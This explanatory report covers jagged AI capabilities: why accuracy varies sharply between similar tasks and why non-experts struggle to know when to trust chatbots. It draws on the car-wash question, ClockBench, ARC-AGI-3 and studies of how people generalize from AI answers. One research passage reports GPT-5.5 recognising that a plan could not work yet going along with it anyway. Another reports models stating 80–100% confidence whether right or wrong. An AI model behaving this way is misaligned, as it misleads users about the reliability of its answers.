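# Jagged AI capabilities and why non-experts cannot tell where AI is reliable

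## What a jagged capability profile is

A jagged capability profile is a pattern of accuracy that rises and falls sharply between tasks that people judge to be equally hard. Researchers apply the idea mostly to the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can solve a difficult mathematics problem and then fail on a question a child could answer. This is a nuisance for people who can check the answers, and it leaves everyone else to guess which ones to trust.

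Most people would easily decide to walk to a coffee shop 100 meters away but drive to a car wash at the same distance, because the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both questions on seven AI models that anyone can download, measuring how probable each model made the answers "walk" and "drive". All seven gave "walk" the higher probability for the coffee shop. Six of the seven also did so for the car wash, in all six wordings of that question.

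Larger commercial systems do better on the whole, but some still make the mistake. Li and colleagues also gave ten models 100 short scenarios that each contained an unstated requirement. When the requirement was that some object be present at the destination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as it stood in July 2026, chose correctly in 47% of its tries, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly all of these right. The car-wash question spread on social media in February 2026 and could have entered the models' training data, which may partly explain Claude's result. On a separate set of everyday questions with a hidden trap, from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the trap only 44.5% of the time. The researchers had picked those questions because a strong model failed them, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday error rates.

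### Language models, benchmarks and averages

The systems discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes how developers build one. At the core is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values (about 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3). In training, the network receives text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the values to make the missing word more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and video transcripts. Afterwards they train the model further to hold a conversation and follow instructions, partly by paying people to pick the best of several replies.

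Learning to predict words can give a model other skills. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows this with the 15 puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order. He writes each solved game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols, giving the starting board, then the tile that moves at each step, then a full stop. A model that continues such a sentence correctly is solving the puzzle, because the next word is the next move. The same holds, much more loosely, for a general model trained on internet text. That text includes medical advice, chess games and train timetables, and predicting it well requires some skill in each. But nobody specifies beforehand which skills the model should acquire, or how evenly, so developers have to test it to find out what it can do.

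The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. GSM8K, a well-known one, has more than eight thousand word problems at elementary-school level. Accuracy is the share of questions the system gets right. As Mitchell points out, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the system would still be right if someone reworded a question slightly. Accuracy can also overstate the system's ability if the training text included the test questions. GPT-4, for example, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

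Even an honest accuracy figure has a more basic limitation, because it can hide a kind of question that the system usually gets wrong. In an invented example, a benchmark contains 1,000 questions about errands. Of these, 900 resemble the coffee question, and the system gets 95% of them (855) right. The other 100 resemble the car-wash question, and it gets 45% of them (45) right. The total is 900 correct answers, so the developer can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy.

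A user who sees the 90% score and then asks a car-wash question will expect a wrong answer one time in ten, but the system gets these questions wrong 55% of the time. They make up a tenth of all the questions and account for 55 of the system's 100 errors. A rival system that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question would meet the user's expectation and have the same score, so the user couldn't tell the two systems apart by their scores.

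The 90% also depends on the mix of questions in the test. The same system would be 70% accurate for someone whose errands are half the coffee kind and half the car-wash kind. Benchmark designers choose their mix for their own reasons, and it need not match a user's.

The real figures for GPT-5.4 are much like the invented ones. It chose correctly in 92% of all 100 scenarios where the unstated requirement applied, but in only 47% of the subset about presence. The people who rated the same scenarios chose the right action about 96% of the time, though the comparison somewhat favors them because Li and colleagues used their ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

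### Two meanings of "frontier"

Writers on this subject often speak of a frontier between what AI can and cannot do, and they mean one of two different lines.

One line, the reliability frontier, separates the questions a system answers accurately enough for the use at hand from those it does not, so its position depends on how much accuracy the use requires. If 80% is enough, the coffee questions in the example lie inside the frontier and the car-wash questions outside. Someone who needs 99% should treat both kinds as outside, and someone who only wants ideas to check later might accept 40% and put both inside. This is the line that matters in Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), where users struggle because a model can be very good on average while its accuracy varies between questions and is hard to infer for any particular one.

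The other line concerns what happens to people who use the system. It comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In their usage, a task lies inside the "jagged technological frontier" if people do it better with the AI's help than without, and outside if they do it worse. (The consultants, who had GPT-4, did better on a set of 18 tasks and worse on a task that the researchers had chosen to lie outside.)

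The reliability frontier and Dell'Acqua's frontier can fall in different places. Suppose a system answers 45% of a set of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. By almost any standard, that is outside the reliability frontier. Yet a person who knows nothing about the subject, and would otherwise guess, goes from 25% to 45% by copying the system's answers, so for that person the task is inside the frontier in Dell'Acqua's sense. A specialist who is right 90% of the time alone would drop to 45% by copying. Real users also edit, double-check, argue with the output or stop thinking about the problem, and all of this affects which side of Dell'Acqua's frontier a task falls on.

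The consultants' results don't transfer directly to people with less knowledge. The participants were highly educated and worked on familiar kinds of task, so AI had to meet a high standard to improve their work. On a task where AI made the consultants' work worse, it might still help a beginner. AI could also help consultants on a task but make a beginner's work worse, if a consultant would notice a flaw that the beginner would pass along. When discussing the consultants' experiment, this report uses "inside" and "outside" as Dell'Acqua and colleagues defined them. Elsewhere, the words refer to the reliability frontier.

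### Jagged compared with what people expect

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers instantly but cannot spell a word. Its abilities are very uneven by human standards, but this misleads nobody because people know what calculators are for. A language model accepts any question in ordinary language and replies in fluent prose, so people have little to judge its abilities by except their experience of other people. In people, abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a theorem, for example, can usually compare two decimal numbers.

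"Jagged" describes a relation between a system and the people judging it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues draw the frontier as an irregular boundary crossing a line of tasks that seem equally difficult to workers, and they locate the jaggedness in the gap between what the AI does well and what one would expect from human abilities. According to The Indian Express, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that some things work extremely well and others fail badly, in each case "by human standards". He contrasted this with human knowledge and problem-solving, which he described as correlated and improving together from birth to adulthood. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack some of the mental abilities that produce human performance, and that people therefore badly misjudge how an AI's success on one task will carry over to the next. This is more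 an argument about causes than a measurement of people's intuitions.

A profile can therefore become less jagged in two ways. The system can improve on the questions it used to get wrong, or people can learn to expect the failures. For example, a teacher who has found that a chatbot drafts good lesson plans but miscounts the words in them no longer expects chatbots to do both tasks equally well.

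AI systems have improved considerably. SimpleBench is a collection of more than 200 trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations that its makers chose because ordinary people find them manageable. In the makers' results, the best model, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%, and a group of nine people without special training scored 83.7%. With so few people, that is close to a tie. Current systems therefore don't fail easy questions in general. Their failures are fewer and more scattered than before, but not obviously easier to predict.

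The vocabulary is recent. The working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which uses the phrase "jagged technological frontier", appeared on September 18, 2023, and the journal version followed in 2026. Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on July 25, 2024. His example was a model giving the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the working paper, replied within three minutes with a link to it. Twenty minutes later, Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired the phrase.

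Others now use "jagged competence" to mean strong performance together with failures on particular inputs. "Jagged" only describes this pattern. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) observes that the pattern is easy to see but hard to explain, because in a large system researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task needs or whether the system carries them out.

### Non-experts, and the two ways to guess wrong

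A non-expert is someone who cannot tell from their own knowledge whether an answer is right. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the question. A heart surgeon, for example, is a non-expert on tenancy law. Nearly everyone is an expert on whether a car needs to be at the car wash, so when an AI gets that wrong, the mistake is funny and does little harm.

Other failures give no visible sign. For Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a journalist asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a handful of questions about recent events. Claude correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup and the main new feature of Apple's Siri assistant, but it said the newest iPhone was the iPhone 17 series when the iPhone 18 Pro was already out. This was one informal test, and ChatGPT and Gemini got the iPhone right. Still, a person who has to ask which iPhone is newest could not see the error,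 and Claude's two correct answers would, if anything, make them more likely to believe the third.

Reliance means acting on an AI's answer, and over-reliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is the more familiar worry, but non-experts also lose something by rejecting good answers. In the errand example, suppose the user could instead ask a friend who gets 75% of either kind of question right. Asking the AI all 1,000 questions gives 900 correct answers, while asking the friend all of them gives 750. The best policy is to ask the AI the coffee questions and the friend the car-wash questions, which gives 855 plus 75, or 930.

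Compared with that policy, trusting the AI on every question gives 30 fewer correct answers, and never using it gives 180 fewer. But wrongly trusting the AI lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on each car-wash question, while wrongly avoiding it lowers accuracy by only 20 points on each coffee question. Avoiding the AI loses more answers in total only because coffee questions are nine times as common. With a different mix of questions, or a more accurate friend, the totals could easily reverse.

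Counting answers also treats all mistakes as equal, but a wrong answer about a drug interaction can do more damage than a hundred needless phone calls to a pharmacist. Someone who mainly asks such high-stakes questions may be right to refuse a system that would answer most other questions well. To choose sensibly, users must know roughly which kind of question they are asking, and non-experts often don't. They may have read that AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or seen a chatbot recommend walking to the car wash, but they can't tell from either whether to believe what a chatbot has just told them about their tenancy agreement.

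## How accuracy differs between tasks that look alike, and why

### Changing only the surface of a question

One direct way to find uneven accuracy is to take a question that a model answers correctly, change something that shouldn't matter, and ask again. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the elementary-school word problems in GSM8K into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed, although the problems required the same reasoning. The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to the problems. One problem asked how many kiwis a boy had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered accuracy by as much as 65%.

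Those results came from 2024 models. Li and colleagues included a similar check in their 2026 test of ten models on everyday scenarios. They added a harmless clause to each scenario, such as that a couch had a light gray fabric cover, and the models' results changed by at most about two percentage points. Such details no longer do much harm, at least in questions with two options.

Numbers can still make a model less reliable when they lead it to calculate. Each item in the set by Wu and colleagues describes a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounds it with quantities. The more irrelevant numbers an item contained, the less often the 12 models pointed out the problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did so on 54.8% of the items, and eight models did so on fewer than 30%. The set was deliberately difficult, but the models mostly knew the relevant facts.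 When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying facts without the planning task, the models showed most of the knowledge that had seemed to be missing.

Li and colleagues studied how this happens by varying only the distance in the question. You need the car at a car wash however far away it is, so the distance should not affect the answer. They asked the seven downloadable models about distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. In six of them, the preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car there only shifted the curve, so that these models switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose "drive" at every distance, but this doesn't show that it understood the problem, because its curve also sloped with distance. Its preference for walking was weak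 to begin with, with odds of only about 2.5 to 1 in favor of walking to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

A correct answer to one question can be a poor guide to the next. Li and colleagues wrote each of their 100 scenarios in two versions to catch models that give the right answer only by default. One version has an unstated requirement, and the other removes it with a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", which reverses the sensible choice.

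| | Correct when the requirement applies | Correct when the edit removes it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column but makes nearly twice as many errors as the raters in the second column. It may be following a rule in cases where the rule doesn't apply, like someone who always drives to the car wash, even to buy a gift card.

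The text around a question also affects accuracy, even when the user never sees that text. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* grew out of an interview-coaching app that answered "drive" to the car-wash question when every chatbot its developers tried answered "walk". A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the question with a short set of reasoning instructions called STAR. With those instructions alone, the model answered "drive" in all 100 tries. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, it answered "drive" in 6 of 20 tries with one such prompt and in none of 20 with another. The samples of 20 are small, but the gap is large. Companies usually place instructions like these ahead of the user's question, so two apps built on the same model can look identical but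 differ in reliability.

### Whether easy questions are safe

If AI accuracy were uneven only above some level of difficulty, people could trust a system on easy questions and check it on hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a level in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024). They tested three families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM) on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and converting information from one form to another, with each kind of task ranging from very easy to very hard. Addition problems, for instance, got harder as the number of carries rose. The researchers also asked people how hard they expected the questions to be, and used difficulty scales that agreed with those expectations.

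Errors were more common on questions that people expected to be difficult. But the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions that they answered without errors. Training also changed how the models failed. Early models often gave an evasive or irrelevant reply, which at least alerted the user. Later models nearly always gave an answer that looked sensible, so more of their failures were wrong answers.

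Zhou and colleagues then showed the models' answers to people recruited online and asked whether each was correct, with the option of saying they were unsure. The participants accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct, depending on the task and its difficulty. Even on easy questions, they did not reliably catch the models' errors. These participants are closer to the non-experts this report is about than consultants or doctors are, though they were judging answers in a survey and did not have to act on them.

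The most advanced model in that study was GPT-4. Current systems often reason at length before they answer and can run code, so they are unlikely to get a long addition wrong. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that, as of the summer of 2026, models were still not reliable on easy questions in general. Their raters found the scenarios easy, yet all ten models failed a noticeable share of them in one version or the other.

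The way a model answers gives users little warning that it may be wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models asked how sure they are mostly answer between 80% and 100%, whether they are right or wrong. Wu and colleagues found a partial exception. On 21.7% of their items, about two fifths of its failures, GPT-5.5 recognized that the plan couldn't work but went along with it anyway. A user who read such a reply carefully might find the objection. In most of the other failures, the model worked through the plan without objecting.

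### Which failures have lasted into late 2026

Ethan Mollick, who helped to run the consultants' experiment, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the jaggedness of the newest models "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and has become harder to describe. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He checked the result by hand and with other AI systems and found no major errors, but there were problems of taste that the model did not catch by itself. The first version was accurate but joyless, the second was a children's game, and the model offered confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them.

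ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, but in the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, wrote out a winning strategy for each game, used AI tools to compare the models' recorded reasoning with it, and had a person check the findings, according to its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two. The models also kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and then played the wrong game.

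By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation reported both scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model can remember.

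Memory matters because a model can take in only so much text at once. In a long session, the usual remedy has been to compress the earlier part into a summary, which may leave out details such as why an attempt failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer method in its coding tool Codex, where the model keeps notes and can search the earlier text. The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing models, while the 99.9% figure is better evidence of what this model can do with the right software built for it. Someone who reads either figure and then opens a chat window doesn't know which one, if either, applies there.

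Clock reading has improved more slowly. In September 2025, Alek Safar published ClockBench, a set of 180 analog clock faces. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that people's median error at the time was 3 minutes, while the best model's was an hour. The weakest models were off by about three hours, the same as random guessing, because errors on a 12-hour dial range from zero to six hours. In spring 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the top model's accuracy at 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 13.3% at launch to 66.7% by September 2026.

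AI models have had mixed success with an early-2026 question about whether to walk or drive somewhere nearby when the car itself has to get there. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away, and they told him to walk, The Indian Express reported. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes how Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, asked 53 of them a car-wash version of the question ten times each. Only five were consistently right. By July, some models almost always answered this kind of question correctly, but others still didn't. Li and colleagues also asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on one's car, and their ten models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. These tests came too early to include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable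 5.2, so they don't show whether Mollick is right about the newest systems.

In tests, newer systems still fail at some simple-looking tasks that involve seeing or handling things. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* gave models 161 questions about scientific images and asked each question three times. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them, or 64%. The same organization had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, played a toy piano perfectly. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine together placed five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, new control software also made a difference, raising Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 tries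 in 10 to 10 in 10.

Mollick's description therefore fits writing, research and code much better than it fits images and physical work. It also comes from a skilled user with early access to a top model. In 2026, The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported Andrej Karpathy's view that people who know AI from free chatbots and people who use the best paid systems for technical work are talking past each other. In his example, OpenAI's free voice mode would get silly questions wrong while its paid coding model spent an hour successfully reorganizing a large program. Many non-experts have probably used only the free chatbots.

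### Rare tasks and rare answers

Language models are unevenly accurate partly because they learn to continue text in a probable way. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that these models would do better when a task is common in their training text and when the right answer is probable text, even if probability is irrelevant to the task. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message shouldn't matter. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with other shifts that are no harder. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, was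 far more accurate overall when the same group tested it in 2024, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable.

This cause is easy to see in the 15-puzzle model because we know all of its training data. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, had a program solve each one, and trained a small model on the written solutions. He then tested the model on 3,000 new random boards. It solved all but two, and on 2,996 it played exactly the moves the program would have played. It couldn't have memorized these solutions, since it was trained on only a million of the more than ten trillion possible boards.

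Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move away from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop.

The reason is that the training boards were random, and a random board is almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so in a million training boards the model most likely never saw an easy start. Every training game passed through nearly solved boards near its end, but those positions came after a long list of moves, and the model never had to read them as opening boards. A person would see the same position in both cases, but the two can be quite different inputs for a system that learns from sequences of symbols.

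A user who had watched this model solve hard boards would probably expect, wrongly, that it could solve easy ones. If they wanted to be safe, they would make the same mistake by giving it the easiest boards. The model's confidence wouldn't help, because it gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. The only useful sign is that a solved board is an odd thing to ask someone to solve. To notice it, the user has to consider how unusual a request is instead of how hard it is.

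With larger systems, people can only sometimes guess what was common in the training data. Most people could guess that a chatbot has seen more about a famous disease than about a village bylaw. They are less likely to realize that photographs of clocks on the internet keep repeating a few times of day, especially 10:10. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) gives this as part of the explanation for poor clock reading. The bias toward 10:10 is clearer in image generators. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks. When he specified no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When he asked 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, all three clocks were right in only 34% of the images. Describing the position of the hands in words didn't help, but supplying a drawn dial to copy raised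 the figure to 75%.

In these tasks, wrong answers tend toward the usual case. Anyone who can tell the time will notice such an error in a drawing of a clock, but someone who sends a chatbot a photo of a gauge they can't read themselves will see only a plausible number.

### Answers that a computer can check

After the first round of training on text, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful kind more likely. This requires scores that a computer can produce easily and in large numbers. A program can run code to see whether it passes its tests, or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Nobody has an equally good automatic test for whether a letter to a landlord strikes the right tone. In a 2025 essay quoted by The Decoder, Karpathy argued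 that "the more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation" by these methods. This would explain why AI has progressed faster in programming and mathematics than in advice and writing.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola add that the benchmarks developers use to guide their work provide little coverage of areas such as common sense and monitoring one's own mistakes. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practicing three chess endgames in which White can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including draggable pieces, but couldn't reliably produce legal positions. In one position it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which can't happen in chess. The app had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake.

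This account explains broad differences between fields better than it explains particular failures. A computer can easily check whether a model has read a clock correctly or assembled a jigsaw puzzle, yet models have been bad at both. August (2026), a screenwriter who spent a few hours on the jigsaw problem, found in informal tests in July 2026 that the leading models were hopeless at it. Even when a task can be scored, a developer still has to choose to train models on it. The rapid rise in ClockBench scores after its publication would fit this, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they trained on clocks.

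Of all the causes, this one is the most useful to a lay user, who can ask whether a computer could check the answer to their question and be more careful if it couldn't. But that test describes a field or, at best, a kind of task, and a single piece of work can mix parts a computer can check with parts it can't. In the chess app, the code that displays the pieces is the well-practiced part, and it works. A user who doesn't play chess sees a good-looking board that responds to the mouse and has no reason to doubt the positions on it. The errors that remain after this training are also more often ones the user can't check, because when a program can check a piece of work, a user can sometimes run the check too.

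### Steps that a model learns only in part

Most useful tasks take several steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Accuracy can therefore differ greatly between two requests that sound equally simple, because one takes many more steps.

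Newer models do somewhat better than this formula predicts. The formula implies that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about 0.3 times as long as those it completes half the time. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola estimate the ratio at about 0.2 for models since GPT-4, which means that the risk of failure falls as the work goes on. They estimate 0.04 for people, who notice mistakes and go back to fix them. This helps much more on long tasks than on short ones.

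The steps themselves may also be uneven. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Ioannis Tsiokos studied this with a game simple enough that he could calculate every right answer. Each round shows the network a board of four records, and each record puts a weight of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9 twelfths into one of five slots. The first step is to add up the weights in each slot.

The second step uses only the weights in slot 1. A total of 12 or less makes the board Low, 24 or more makes it High, and anything in between makes it Neutral. A High board turns a hidden switch on, a Low board turns it off, and a Neutral board leaves it as it was. The next board is Low with probability 1/2 if the switch is off, and High with probability 1/2 if it is on. The other two outcomes have probability 1/4 each. For instance, weights of 2, 3, 4 and 4 add up to 13, so the board is Neutral and the switch doesn't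 change. If the 3 were a 2, the total would be 12 and the board would turn the switch off.

Tsiokos trained small networks with about 40,000 adjustable values, three for each version of the experiment, to predict the category of the next board. In the basic version he never showed them the slot totals. He tested for the totals with a probe, a simple program that tries to read a quantity off a network's internal values. Training made the networks good at the part of the first step that it rewarded. The probe could recover the slot-1 total on 26% to 37% of boards before training and on 97% to 98% after. For the other four slots, whose totals the prediction doesn't need, its success fell from between 24% and 37% to between 5% and 10%, though part of that fall comes from the way the probe works.

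The three networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, well under the 0.01 that Tsiokos had set as the passing mark. He then built particular sequences of boards, such as a High board followed by several Neutral ones, to test whether the networks kept track of the switch. None of the three passed. On the worst of these sequences, each network's probabilities were off by about 0.25, the full difference between the probabilities with the switch on and with it off, so each did about as badly as if it had the switch in the wrong position.

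In a later version, Tsiokos tested three networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals. They put 58, 328 and 87 boards in the wrong category. Of those 473 errors, 433 were on boards with a slot-1 total near one of the two cutoffs (11 to 13, or 23 to 25), although only 3.8% of all boards have such a total.

Further experiments changed one thing at a time. Some networks had learned to output the totals without using them in their predictions. Connecting the totals to the predictions cut the misreadings from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. Networks that received exact totals made 0, 0 and 2 misreadings when each possible total had its own input, and 317, 121 and 10 when the same totals were given as fractions. Training could also undo what a network had learned. Tsiokos further trained networks that added up correctly in all 1,555 test cases, this time on the prediction alone. After a single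 adjustment, they were right in 393, 5 and 518 cases.

Within each comparison the training examples were the same, so gaps in training data, the source of error in Gans's model, can't be the whole explanation. But these networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model, and some of their failures remain unexplained. Tsiokos says that no one has yet tested whether larger systems behave this way.

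If they do, a lay user would have almost no way to tell which of the networks' predictions to trust, because they look the same on either side of a cutoff. Someone who knew the rules of the game could be suspicious of borderline totals, much as an accountant looks more closely at an income just above a tax threshold, but that person would already have some expertise.

### Scores that rise together

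There is a good argument that AI's jaggedness is overstated. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has found strong correlations even between benchmarks in different subjects. This wouldn't happen if abilities were scattered at random. Something like general ability seems to be improving, and a person choosing between two systems can learn a good deal from their overall scores.

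The pattern appears even among trick questions. Wu and colleagues' set includes one category of plans that use a tool unfit for the job and another of plans that substitute a lookalike for the real thing, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes. Across their 12 models, the published scores on the two categories have a correlation of about 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

But a correlation of this kind compares models with one another, while a user typically has one model and wants to compare questions. Suppose five models score 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% on questions like the coffee-shop one, and 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% on questions like the car-wash one. The correlation is perfect, even though every model scores 40 points lower on the second kind.

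Even when the correlation is high, a user who picks the model with the better overall score may get the worse one for their type of question. In Wu and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than GPT-5.5 overall (54.8% to 45.5%) and on the lookalikes (63.1% to 46.4%), but lower on the unfit tools (30.3% to 52.8%).

Shared weaknesses also make it less useful to check an answer with a second system. In a broader test, Li and colleagues gave 14 models everyday questions with an unstated requirement. For 12 of the 14, the hardest type was questions in which something had to be present at the destination. The models averaged 61.5% on these, against 82% to 93% on the other types. When two systems disagree, the user knows that at least one is wrong, but on a question like this both may well give the same wrong answer and tell the user to walk.

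## How people guess what an AI can do from what they have seen

Most people who use a chatbot have seen it answer some questions and have to guess how it will do on the next one. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States and found that awareness that chatbots make things up was widespread. But someone who knows this still can't tell whether a particular answer, such as one about their boiler, is made up.

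People therefore rely on what they have seen the system do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for the rule people follow. The function takes a question, a model's response to it and a second question, and returns how likely the person thinks the model is to answer the second question correctly.

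### How a better model can do worse

Outside a benchmark, people choose what to ask, and they tend to give a system the work they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

Σₓ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *x* is a question, *f* is the model, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of people's questions to this model that are question *x*, so the sum is the share of their questions that the model gets right. Benchmark accuracy has the same form, but with shares that are the same for every model.

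Suppose one model gets everything right that another does, and more. The more capable model can't score lower on any benchmark, but it can do worse in use, because its extra successes may encourage people to ask it questions it gets wrong.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics example, shown here with 100 questions in each subject. A narrow model can do only arithmetic. People try it, see this, and use it only for arithmetic, so it answers all 100 of their questions correctly. A broader model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. People who see it succeed at multivariable calculus may assume that it can do all three. They then ask it 300 questions, and it answers 200 of them correctly, or 67%.

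The broader model does at least as well as the narrow one on every question and gives twice as many right answers, but it is less accurate in use. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and unasked questions do neither, then its 200 right and 100 wrong answers are worth the same as the narrow model's 100 right ones. The broader model therefore leaves people worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. A user who knew about the gap would skip the 100 questions the model gets wrong and get 200 right answers out of 200.

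Vafa and colleagues also prove that, for any two models where one is better overall, the weaker one can do better on the questions people choose to ask, unless the better model is never wrong or the weaker one is never right. In the proof, people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Real people don't behave like that, so how often such reversals happen depends on how people generalize from what they have seen.

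### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran a survey on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had responded to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the model. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from exam questions in law, chemistry and literature to puzzles meant to be hard for language models. The researchers didn't select respondents for expertise, so most were probably non-experts on most of the questions.

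For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's response to one did not change people's estimate for the other. A correct answer about a TV sitcom, for instance, gives people no reason to change their estimate for an arithmetic question. The researchers therefore used early responses to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and included more of them in later rounds. As a result, people revised their estimates more often in the full data than they would have with random pairs.

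When people do revise their estimates, they follow patterns that a computer can learn. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would lead to a revision. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for a prediction based only on whether the observed answer was right. GPT-4, given just ten examples, scored 64%, so a much more capable model can still be worse than BERT at predicting what people will expect from it.

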